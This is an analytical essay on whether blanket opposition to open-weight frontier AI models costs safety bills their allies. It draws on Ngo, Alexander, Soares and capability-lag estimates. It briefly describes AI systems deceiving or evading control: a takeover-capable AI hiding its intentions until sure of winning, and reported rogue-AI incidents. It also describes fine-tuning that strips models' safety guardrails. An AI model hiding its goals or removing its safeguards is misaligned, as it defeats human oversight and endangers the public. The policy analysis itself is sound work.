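# Does opposing all open-weight frontier AI models cost AI safety legislation its allies?

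## What opposing all open-weight frontier releases means, and whose support is at stake

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access to them, while several other companies, most of them Chinese, publish models that come fairly close in ability. People who want strict AI safety laws disagree about how to treat these releases. Some oppose the open release of any frontier model, whatever its tested capabilities (blanket opposition). Others think blanket opposition drives away people whose help a safety law needs.

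A coalition cost is the support that a bill or movement loses because of one of its demands. The size of this cost for blanket opposition to open-weight frontier models became a more pressing question in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the American frontier, and officials in Washington began to consider restrictions. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter defending open weights. Estimating the coalition cost requires first establishing what the blanket stance is and who holds it.

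### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

Training a language model adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* likens to dials, hold most of what the model has learned. An open-weight release puts them on the internet as a file.

Anyone with the file can run the model without the developer seeing the conversation. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose, at little cost compared with the original training. They usually can't rebuild the model from scratch, because most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and much of the code. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) therefore prefer "open-weight" in *Beyond the Binary* to "open-source", which implies more transparency than these releases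 provide.

"Anyone can run it" is also not true of every open model. Many fit on a laptop, but Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights alone fill about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Most people who use a model of that size will rent it from a hosting company, which governments can regulate. But a well-funded criminal group or a foreign state can run the model on its own hardware.

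The safety worry comes mainly from fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a cyberattack. That training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so fine-tuning can undo it. In its 2024 *Public Safety* analysis, the US telecommunications agency NTIA noted that people get round the safeguards of closed models too, but that this is easier with the weights in hand, and that outsiders will struggle to notice unless the person uploads the altered model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point to thousands of models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, from which someone has deliberately stripped the guardrails. Hundreds of these derive from a single OpenAI release, gpt-oss. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident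 while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

A company that finds a fault in a closed model can patch it, cut off an abusive customer or withdraw the model altogether. After an open release, it can do none of this to the copies other people have downloaded. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Meta's prohibited military use, but its models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work anyway. A release is irrevocable in this sense, so testing before publication is the developer's last chance to find faults while it still controls the model. Governments can do somewhat more after release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

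Supporters of openness value the same permanence. As Slater points out, a developer who changes its mind can't take widely used open software away from everyone who has built on it. Both sides agree that a release can't be revoked, but they disagree about how much harm will result. The record up to mid-2025 doesn't settle that disagreement. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by then, but warned against treating its absence as evidence of safety.

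### Four positions that people confuse

"They want to ban open source" can refer to at least four different positions. The clauses below are illustrations and are not from any bill.

| Position | A clause that would express it | Effect on a small open model | Effect on an open frontier model that tests as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category ban | "No person may publish the weights of a language model." | Illegal | Illegal |
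| Blanket opposition | "No person may publish the weights of a frontier model." | Legal | Illegal |
| Side-effect rule | "A developer must be able to shut down every copy of its model." | Depends on which models the law covers | Legal on paper, impossible in practice |
| Common tests | "No developer may release a model, open or closed, until it passes tests for dangerous capabilities." | Legal | Legal |

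Almost nobody influential asks for a ban on all open-weight frontier models. The explicit example is *Frontier open-source and open-weight LLMs should be heavily regulated* (Lanzos, 2026), an opinion piece on a personal website, which says that open-weight language models "should be banned and heavily regulated". It carries little weight because it is one person's view.

Blanket opposition has clearer precedents. On 29 September 2023, protesters outside Meta's San Francisco office demanded that the company stop publishing its models' weights, which they called "irreversible proliferation"; insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023) names Holly Elmore as the organiser. Among current writers, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes closest to this position. A section of his July 2026 newsletter, thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, is titled "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This".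 That heading isn't a legislative demand, however, and in the same newsletter he backs a bill that does not restrict open models.

That bill is the AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It also shows how side-effect rules work. Large AI companies would have to be able to shut down a model, or customers' access to it, on request or in a crisis, with fines of around $20 million a day. Developers can't shut down weights that other people have downloaded, so the sponsors' definitions cover only models that a company hosts itself. Without that limit, the shutdown duty would amount to a ban on open release, even if the bill never mentioned openness.

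Liability can have a similar effect. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to the training of more powerful models, would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. The October 2024 version of its proposal lists this among measures that would slow AI down (PauseAI 2024). A company with a closed model can manage this risk by watching its customers, but one that publishes weights would be liable for crimes committed by people it has never heard of, perhaps including those who use derivative models, which others make by modifying the original. The 2023 draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* goes further. It would oblige states to prohibit the "deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above a set threshold, which would rule out publishing their weights because that transfers them to everybody.

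The most widely supported position is that open and closed models should face the same tests. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that every model, including Chinese open-weight ones, should have to pass assessments for cyberattack, bioweapon and loss-of-control risks before entering the American market. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* makes the same case about the federal government's voluntary review programme. Anthropic, which denies wanting to ban open-weight models, also takes this position. These proposals all use a capability threshold, a level of tested dangerous ability above which a rule applies.

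The line between common tests and blanket opposition is less firm than the table suggests. A sensible test of an open model has to measure what it can do without its safeguards, because someone will remove them. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. A closed model of equal ability can pass because its developer can monitor use and ban accounts, which an open model's developer can't do once people run the model themselves. Past some level of capability, a closed model will pass the same tests that an open one fails. If every frontier model reaches that level, supporters of common tests and supporters of blanket opposition will vote the same way. But supporters of common tests would change sides if open models passed the tests or if someone invented safeguards that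 survive fine-tuning. That difference matters considerably to a potential ally deciding whether to trust a bill's sponsors.

### Where the safety organisations stand

Most AI safety organisations had stayed "quietly neutral" on open weights, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who has long written about AI risk. He knew of none that made opposition to open weights a centrepiece of its activism. He wrote that a few had proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but that they treated the conflict as collateral damage. It is worth checking his claims against what the organisations have published, because he admitted that he wasn't fully up to date and he isn't a neutral observer. He thinks a fight over open weights would waste the movement's political capital.

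PauseAI's 2024 proposal supports his point about emphasis, since it never mentions open weights. The group wants an international agency to approve large training runs and deployment to wait until independent testers have found no dangerous capabilities. This severe test would apply to open and closed models alike. The proposal also includes a liability rule as a side-effect measure.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is probably the most pessimistic of the well-known safety organisations. Its draft international agreement sets thresholds that limit the training of all models, open and closed. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), these thresholds spare most household and personal use.

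The Center for AI Safety's position is harder to determine. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which treats the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking or virology as a route to catastrophe and puts nonproliferation alongside deterrence and competitiveness. That same year he also co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which discusses the benefits of open weights as well as the dangers and calls for better tools to manage the risk. People who consider every open frontier release unacceptable don't usually work on making such releases safer. However, neither paper is an official position of the Center.

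This check is only half complete because it omits ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, which also lobby for AI laws and any of which may have a firm view. What it does cover supports Alexander, because very few people publicly defend blanket opposition, and neither PauseAI nor MIRI builds its main proposal around it. But "neutral" is too generous, because a programmer who publishes models would find PauseAI's liability rule about as unwelcome as a ban, even though it isn't aimed at her.

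The 2023 protest suggests one reason the position has so few public defenders. In the comments under the announcement, *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, one reader predicted that the target would backfire because giving a model away looks virtuous to the public and to many technologists. Another commenter, apparently the organiser, replied that the public broadly favoured slowing AI down. But she also called the protest an experiment and said the message about weights had been harder to get across than she expected, even to knowledgeable people. She planned to devote the next several events to a pause, which people could support for many reasons. Writers who want frontier development stopped sometimes separate that demand from a ban on open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that stopping frontier development doesn't require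 such a ban, and discloses that he works for a company that serves open models.

### What each group of possible allies can give a bill

Academics can give expert testimony on questions legislators can't judge for themselves, such as whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen. A witness with no product to sell is more valuable to legislators than a company's lobbyist. Many of these researchers depend on open weights, because a model they can inspect and stress-test is far more useful to them than one they reach through a company's website. They already belong to the safety camp to some degree. Casper and colleagues' paper, for example, lists Hendrycks as a co-author alongside academics such as Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter.

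Open-source developers offer technical credibility, including the ability to spot clauses that can't work. For example, California's Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 law unrelated to frontier AI, requires operating system providers to collect a user's age at account setup and pass an age signal to applications. That works for Apple or Microsoft, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux may have no user accounts at all, and the wording seemed to make even people who contributed bits of code responsible for compliance. Open-source organisations explained the problem, and legislators revised the text to exclude anyone who distributes software under a licence to "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. According to Slater, the core of the law survived. A shutdown duty for AI models rests on the same assumption that one company controls every copy, and a ban on open-weight frontier models would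 antagonise the developers best able to explain where that assumption fails.

Civil-liberties groups can lend a bill authority on constitutional rights. A law against publishing weights restricts the publication of information, so a free-speech challenge is easy to foresee. Lawyers who bring such cases could help sponsors draft a rule that survives one, or they could represent the challengers. Civil-liberties groups don't inherently oppose regulation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology has called for "really robust interventions" to change AI companies' incentives, in remarks reprinted in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. She was speaking about company testing in general, so her remarks aren't evidence of her view on open weights.

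Libertarians and free-market conservatives matter because bipartisan AI safety bills need votes from Republicans who are wary of regulation in general. The Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act, a broader safety bill from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, each have one sponsor from each party. The Abundance Institute (2024), a pro-market group, told the federal government to punish concrete harms after the fact, whether the model involved was open or closed, which leaves little room for any check before release. But not all free-market groups take this view. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes protecting AI companies from antitrust law if they publish open-weight models on a regular schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations. This plan allows for a capability threshold but is hardly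 compatible with blanket opposition, since its whole point is regular open releases.

### Costs of a stance and costs of a rumour

If a possible ally opposes a bill because its backers want to stop all open frontier releases, their stance has lost them that ally, and dropping the demand might win the ally back. They have no such demand to drop if the ally is mistaken about what they want.

The second situation is common. Jeffries, an open-source advocate, writes in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again* that "Big companies and activists want to make open source AI illegal", a claim that doesn't match the published proposals of PauseAI or MIRI. Mowshowitz reports that the first analysis he saw of the FRONTIER Act found that the bill would not kill open source, but judged it awful because a regulator could later move the thresholds. Mowshowitz is hostile to this kind of criticism, but if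 his account is fair, an explicit concession won the sponsors no support from that critic. He expects open-source advocates to distrust the Kill Switch Act's exemption in the same way.

Some attributions are justified. After Anthropic denied that it wanted a ban, Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, replied that the company merely wanted to ban everything that makes such models good. This complaint is about effects, so even a sincere denial of intent doesn't answer it. Rules that restrict open models as a side effect are open to the same complaint. Fixing those rules requires changing their text, as California's legislators did with the age law, rather than changing anyone's slogans.

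An opponent's statement that a bill "kills open source" is therefore weak evidence that the bill lost support because its backers opposed all open-weight frontier releases. Better evidence would be an organisation that cites that blanket opposition as its reason for not supporting the bill, and then supports a similar bill whose backers never took that position.

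## The case that blanket opposition costs safety legislation its allies

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in July 2024 that fighting open weights is bad politics, and Scott Alexander argued the same in August 2026. Both take the risk of AI takeover seriously. Ngo thinks attacks on open source turn people who might have stayed indifferent into organised opponents. Alexander thinks the fight can wait, because misuse of open models will give some warning before it becomes catastrophic. Either claim could be true without the other.

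### How a demand can recruit its own opponents

Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, calls the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that significantly increase its power, whatever its motives. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence inside governments and companies, and trying to prevent the release of information such as model weights. He doesn't think these are necessarily mistakes, and he accepts that nobody gets anything done without some power-seeking. But outsiders can't easily tell a sincere safety argument from a pretext, since both can lead to the same request for control. So they tend to ignore the stated reasons and look at who would gain power.

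A rule against publishing frontier weights looks bad by that standard. If it works, a few companies control every strong model, and Ngo notes that safety advocates were involved in founding three of the leading ones. An open-source developer could reasonably suspect a power grab. Ngo lists an accelerationist movement focused on open-source AI among the reactions that the safety community has already provoked.

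In the comments under the post, Ngo discussed effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that wants technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. He claimed that safety advocates' hostility to open source played a significant part in turning e/acc from scattered anonymous Twitter accounts into an organised political force. He thought it was perhaps the biggest single cause, because a movement forms more easily when it has an enemy. For comparison, he pointed to Silicon Valley's many disagreements with the Democrats, which existed for years before anyone organised around them. He had also talked to principled libertarians whom he considered too mature to join a movement because of memes. They had moved towards the accelerationists through shared opposition to California's SB 1047, the AI safety bill then before the state legislature.

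The e/acc flags he had seen, which adapted the libertarian slogan "come and take it" to GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), don't quite fit his argument. The slogan is a response to proposals to control computing power, which affect closed developers at least as much as open ones. The flags are evidence that safety proposals gave the movement a rallying cry, but not that opposition to open weights in particular did. The libertarian opposition is also ambiguous evidence, because people could object to SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to open models.

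Ngo also thought many advocates wanted a plan that would work in almost every scenario they feared, and that covering the last few scenarios provoked disproportionate resistance. He suggested designing a proposal to be useless in, say, 20% of those scenarios, or leaving a fifth of the work to other people. Open source was his main example of something to leave out. He wrote that anyone who expects catastrophe to come from a large company or a government should "basically ignore open-source". He expected broad support for regulating the big AI companies within a few years, unless a fight over open source made such proposals toxic first.

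In a later addition to the post, he traced the problem to the belief that it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. People who believe this, he argued, will try to control anyone who might spoil their plan. When those people resist, the planners become more worried and seek even more control.

Ngo made an exception to this advice for people who expect catastrophe to come from competition among many AI systems, as in Dan Hendrycks's argument about natural selection. He thought they were wrong about the danger, but agreed that it made sense for them to keep opposing open source.

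Ngo also compared worrying about open source to "trying to put out candles when your house is on fire". Another commenter asked why he pictured open-source developers as small groups of hackers when Meta was the largest supplier of open weights. That question has more force in 2026. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a July 2026 essay by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, ranked Moonshot third in the world for peak model performance, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Ngo's reasoning still works for someone who thinks the most dangerous system will appear inside a closed company first. But a developer ranked third is hardly a minor concern, and an American law aimed only at American companies wouldn't reach it.

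### Would the opposition have organised anyway?

The main objection in the comments was that e/acc would have opposed AI regulation without being provoked. The commenter who raised it argued that the movement's central belief is in rapid technological progress and that it supports open source as a means to that end, so it would have clashed with anyone who wanted to slow AI development. Even if nobody had ever criticised open source and SB 1047 had never existed, the commenter argued, someone would eventually have proposed a rule that accelerationists disliked, and they would have organised against that instead. Ngo had worried that the reaction might lead directly to a White House strongly opposed to AI regulation, but the commenter thought such a White House was extremely likely anyway.

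Ngo replied that people enthusiastic about innovation can take up many causes. Vivek Ramaswamy, who had run for the Republican presidential nomination, strongly favoured innovation and opposed regulation, but had no strong views on AI. Without AI safety as a convenient enemy, Ngo argued, people with similar instincts might have backed something closer to Ramaswamy's programme. The commenter asked for more evidence that safety advocates had caused the change. Ngo answered that "no legible evidence" came to mind. He was relying on impressions formed as one of the few people with close social ties to both communities.

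That candid answer leaves the causal claim resting on one well-placed observer. Someone with friends in both camps might well notice a shift before it appeared in any data. But nobody else can check how many libertarians he spoke to, or whether they would have opposed SB 1047 if it had affected only closed models.

The commenter and Ngo were also partly arguing about different things. The commenter was asking whether an organised opposition would exist at all, whereas a bill's sponsor also needs to know how big it will be and who will join. Even if an accelerationist lobby was inevitable, it would be a much weaker opponent on its own than with university researchers and civil-liberties lawyers beside it. So even if the objection is correct, blanket opposition would still lose a bill some allies. The objection does suggest that sponsors who drop the demand shouldn't expect to win over committed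 accelerationists.

In a later review beneath one copy of *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, the reviewer accepts Ngo's factual claims but thinks he badly underestimated how hard it is to stop AI safety from becoming a partisan issue. The reviewer argues that because Americans have sorted themselves into two political camps, any issue that gets enough attention will polarise unless the electoral system changes. On this view, advocates must trade off public attention against cross-party support. The reviewer offers no data either. If the claim is right, avoiding a fight over open weights might only delay polarisation, but the delay could be long enough to pass a bill.

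### When waiting is cheaper than acting

Alexander's argument in his Astral Codex Ten post doesn't depend on blanket opposition having already driven anyone away. Citing 9/11 and COVID among other examples, he argues that people resent even small sacrifices to prepare for a disaster before it happens, but after the first one they demand more than the people who warned them ever proposed. Early action therefore uses up a lot of advocates' political capital (their limited goodwill and influence), while action after a first disaster uses very little. He concludes that advocates should push for early action only where waiting for the "first foreshock" would be too late.

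He thinks takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test. A system capable of taking over would have every reason to hide its intentions until it was confident of winning, so there might be no smaller attack to learn from. Research on making such systems safe could also take years, so it would need to start before the first warning.

Alexander doesn't think criminal use of open-weight models is reason enough to ban them now. He expects criminals to hack people with these models and do billions of dollars in damage, and he expects governments to then ban open weights long before the internet stops working. He admits that accepting such losses sounds callous. He thinks it's possible, though it would shock him, that defenders will use open models well enough to make a ban unnecessary. He believes supporters of open weights should get a chance to prove this because of the models' benefits,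 especially access to AI that no company can restrict.

Part of Alexander's reasoning depends on the difference between using a model and building its successor. He objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open when he imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them become a rival frontier laboratory. Modern AI depends on enormous computing power, so someone who downloads a model can use it and fine-tune its behavior but can't cheaply build the next generation from it.

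He recommends that safety advocates publish an honest prediction about open weights and do nothing more about them. He says they can still support good policies that happen to harm open models, if they admit the harm. He argues that a direct fight would use up all their political capital and fail anyway, because the other side is strong and convinced that it is right. Judging by the industry letter of July 2026, the other side is also well organised.

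Nobody can revoke an open-weight model once it is released, so a ban imposed after the first disaster stops only later releases. Waiting is therefore safe only if the last model developers release before the ban is not much more dangerous than the one that prompted it. That is likely if models improve in small, steady steps, but they do not always do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began testing.

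Alexander also assumes that people will recognise the foreshock. Investigators would have no developer's records to consult, so they might never learn that AI was involved, or they might blame the wrong model. Even if they identified the right model, legislators could respond by funding computer security instead of restricting open weights. His prediction of a quick ban is plausible, but it is a guess about how politicians would react.

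### The harder case of bioterrorism

Alexander finds bioterrorism scarier than hacking but still advises waiting. He points out that most bioterrorists are bad at it, and that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. Classic agents such as anthrax and ricin don't scale to mass killing. He also expects AI to make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a slightly more successful anthrax mailing would frighten governments into acting before anyone could wipe out a town.

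The median is not very reassuring here, because the fear is of one extraordinary attack, not a typical one. Alexander himself raises the stronger counterargument that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no attempt before AI goes from slightly better to vastly better.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that serious attempts occur at random, once every two years on average, and that AI takes one year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. At an average rate of *r* attempts a year, the chance of no attempt in *t* years is e^(−*rt*). Here it is e^(−0.5), or about 61%, so more often than not there would be no attempt in that year to serve as a warning.

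Alexander replies that AI help would probably make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier. If it made them four times as frequent, the chance of no attempt would fall to e^(−2), or about 14%. The chance of an attempt therefore depends heavily on an increase that nobody has measured. An attempt is also useful as a warning only if investigators discover that AI helped the attacker.

His second reply is that hacking alone will probably get people's attention before bioterrorism becomes catastrophic. This would help only if a hacking scare led to restrictions broad enough to cover biological knowledge, and legislators might just as easily write a law only about hacking. Bioterrorism is therefore the weakest part of his case for waiting, and someone who considers it the main danger of open models has a good reason to want rules earlier.

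### Are open models really six months behind?

Alexander assumes that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, have been for several years, and will probably stay ahead by about that much. On AI takeover, he thinks that if the closed models are safe and an open one turns out to be dangerous, the closed ones will have had six months to warn people and help them prepare. He doesn't claim that the closed models are safe now, and says that nobody yet knows how to align AI. AISI cares about the gap because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers get equally capable models without safeguards.

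Researchers usually estimate the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. It also had them attack simulated company networks, including one 32-step attack that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model four months older. On the simulated networks, it matched one almost seven months older. AISI considers the networks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

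The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, also assessed GLM-5.2. It judged the model's general ability similar to that of a closed model from December 2025, and its hacking ability similar to that of one from February 2026 (CAISI, 2026). CAISI found a larger gap for another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, which it placed eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates from an index that combines many benchmarks into a single measure of ability. Lambert and Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, both judged Moonshot's model informally when it was announced.

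| Source | Open model | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading open models | General | 3 on average |
| Digital Watch, on a test in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading open models since January | General | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
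| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Interconnects, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General | 3 to 5 |
| Mowshowitz, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | General | At least 4, probably 6 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Six months is a reasonable summary of these numbers, and it fits the early testing of Kimi K3's hacking ability. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable than the newest closed models, and Chris McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that the assessment put it closer to six months behind.

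The claim that the gap is stable has less support. AISI found that open models from most of 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months in hacking, so its 2026 figure is a clear narrowing. Epoch's average gap in general ability widened slightly, from three months to four. The measurements are also rough. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, with an uncertainty range of about 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, which came out three days later, scored 158.2, which is within that range.

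Counting in months can also make the gap look smaller than it is. Epoch put the gap at an average of 8 points from January to May 2026, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Mowshowitz writes of Kimi K3 that "the months are denser now." If progress speeds up, each month of lag represents a larger difference in ability.

All these estimates also give the age of a closed model that an open one has already caught up with, but Alexander and the defenders need to know when an open model will catch up with today's best closed model. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps of April 2026. It also says that nobody should extend its findings to other capabilities, so we can't use them to estimate how much warning there would be about biological weapons.

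An open model can still do harm if its lag behind the closed frontier stays stable. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch later placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier, but also found that it could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Alexander's hacking foreshock may therefore be close.

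Lambert calls the lag a "natural buffer" but thinks it is very short, whether it lasts three, six or nine months. He wants governments to spend the time strengthening their defences and their ability to test models. He argues that heavy regulation of open weights would only slightly delay the inevitable, and might persuade people that they no longer needed to prepare. If he is right, sponsors could drop a clause against open frontier releases without weakening a safety bill much.

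### A worked example

Whether to drop such a clause depends on how much it adds to the bill and how much it reduces the chance of passing. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a safety bill with the clause would provide 1 unit of benefit and has a 20% chance of passing. Without the clause, the bill would provide only 0.7 units, but libertarians and open-source developers would stop fighting it and its chance of passing would rise to 40%. The expected value (benefit times probability) is then 0.20 with the clause and 0.28 without it.

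The fight may also affect later legislation. Suppose the sponsors plan another bill, also worth 1, on a different danger. It has a 30% chance of passing if they keep their allies' goodwill and 20% if they lose it.

| | With the clause | Without the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first bill | 1 | 0.7 |
| Chance that it passes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Expected value of the first bill | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Expected value of the later bill | 0.20 | 0.30 |
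| Total | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Losing goodwill more than doubles the advantage of dropping the clause, from 0.08 to 0.18. Alexander's assumptions are more extreme. He thinks a direct fight would fail and use up all the movement's political capital, which puts both entries in the left-hand column close to zero. On those assumptions, sponsors should drop the clause however valuable it is.

Now suppose that the bill is worth only 0.2 without the clause, because most of the danger comes from open models. Its expected value falls to 0.08, against 0.20 with the clause, so keeping the clause is now better. Keeping it is still slightly better when the later bill is included, at 0.40 against 0.38. Dropping the clause is better only if the bill without it is worth more than 0.5, or more than 0.25 when the later bill is included.

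Mowshowitz gives a reason to think the lower value is realistic. He argues that a safety bill can't work if it exempts all open models. A developer who disliked the bill's requirements could escape them by releasing the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one the law didn't cover.

Sponsors who drop a ban on open frontier releases could still apply the same tests to open and closed models. If that version were worth 0.9 and the original bill without the ban were worth 0.7, the version with tests would have the higher expected value as long as its chance of passing was above about 31%. It might be a better compromise than either extreme if open-source developers believed the tests were fair and not a disguised ban.

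Ngo and Alexander give reasons to expect that a clause against open releases lowers a bill's chance of passing, but neither estimates by how much. Suppose a bill with the clause is worth 1 and has a 20% chance of passing. If the bill without the clause is worth 0.7, a modest rise in that chance, to about 29%, is enough to justify dropping the clause, even without counting any benefit to later bills. If the bill without the clause is worth 0.2, dropping the clause gains nothing on that bill alone, even if it makes passage certain.

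## The case for a clear and uncompromising position

Giving up a demand makes sense only if the milder bill is more likely to pass, or does less damage when it fails. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks people who fear extinction from AI often misjudge this. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) tells them to say what they believe, loudly and often, even if they work in policy. He doesn't mention open-weight models in the post, so applying his advice to them is an inference.

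### How a mild proposal can look suspicious

Suppose a legislator hears that AI may kill everyone, then reads a bill that mainly requires AI companies to file annual safety reports. She might wonder why people who believed their own warning would ask for so little. Soares, who describes California's SB 1047 in roughly these terms, calls the mismatch "fishy" and thinks listeners can often sense it. They may then look for another motive, such as regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out.

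Soares cites two Republicans' remarks about AI regulation as evidence. Senator Ted Cruz said it would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology companies. Soares concludes that politicians thought they were hearing about an ordinary young industry and never took in the warning about extinction. But only Vance's remark is about regulatory capture, and neither remark, as Soares quotes it, mentions SB 1047. Both men might have made the same objections to a bill that was explicitly about extinction.

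Soares calls the alternative courage, which he defines by what people say rather than how aggressively they say it. He accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash, and he thinks someone can name extinction as their main worry while politely offering to work with a senator on other things. In the comments, he approves of telling people that the race to superintelligence is ridiculously risky and shouldn't happen, but he disapproves when someone whose real worry is superintelligence says "we can all agree" that AI-assisted bioweapons would be bad.

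Soares also describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest claim was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years. Soares can't share all the details of such dinners, so outsiders can't verify his account.

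### What the replies to his book show

Soares's main evidence comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. When they asked a wide range of people to endorse it before publication, Soares found the response much better than he had expected.

| Whom they approached | How they responded |
|---|---|
| National security professionals (about seven) | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
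| People they could reach through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry | Almost all thought the issue important, and most endorsed the book |
| Famous strangers | Few replied |
| Media personalities | Many don't endorse books but offered an interview |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |

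Soares is open about how he selected this evidence. The national security group is the most useful because he says how many people he approached: seven, of whom five replied favourably. They weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, that result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a third to nine-tenths. The people he reached through friends of friends had a social reason to be kind. He couldn't recall any such approach that failed, but he admits that the table he kept of these attempts "quickly devolved into chaos".

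Endorsing a book is also easier than voting for a bill. A bill most needs the support of elected officials, and no member of Congress who had praised the book privately was willing to do so in public. The replies are decent evidence that a blunt warning doesn't put off serious people, as many advocates fear it will, but they are much weaker evidence about whether legislators will support a blunt law.

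The book later became a New York Times bestseller, as MIRI (2025) noted in its fundraising appeal. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) says that a talk by Soares at Harvard made an impression, citing a survey of views before and after it. But people who choose to attend a talk about AI risk are not typical voters.

By autumn 2026, MIRI was writing that the global conversation on AI had begun. It also mentioned a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, calls from AI executives and employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI systems, any of which could have changed minds without a book. A commenter under Soares's post had already argued that Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff were receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that he suspected blunt advocates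 deserved much of the credit for later changes.

### Was SB 1047 too bold or too timid?

Soares has friends who helped draft SB 1047. He had advised making the bill much more explicit about extinction and the need for rules with strong enforcement. The drafters wrote something milder, the legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. One of the drafters took the veto as proof that Soares's advice was completely wrong. The drafter thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that diluting it a little more might have saved it. Soares thought the bill had failed to make politicians understand what it was for.

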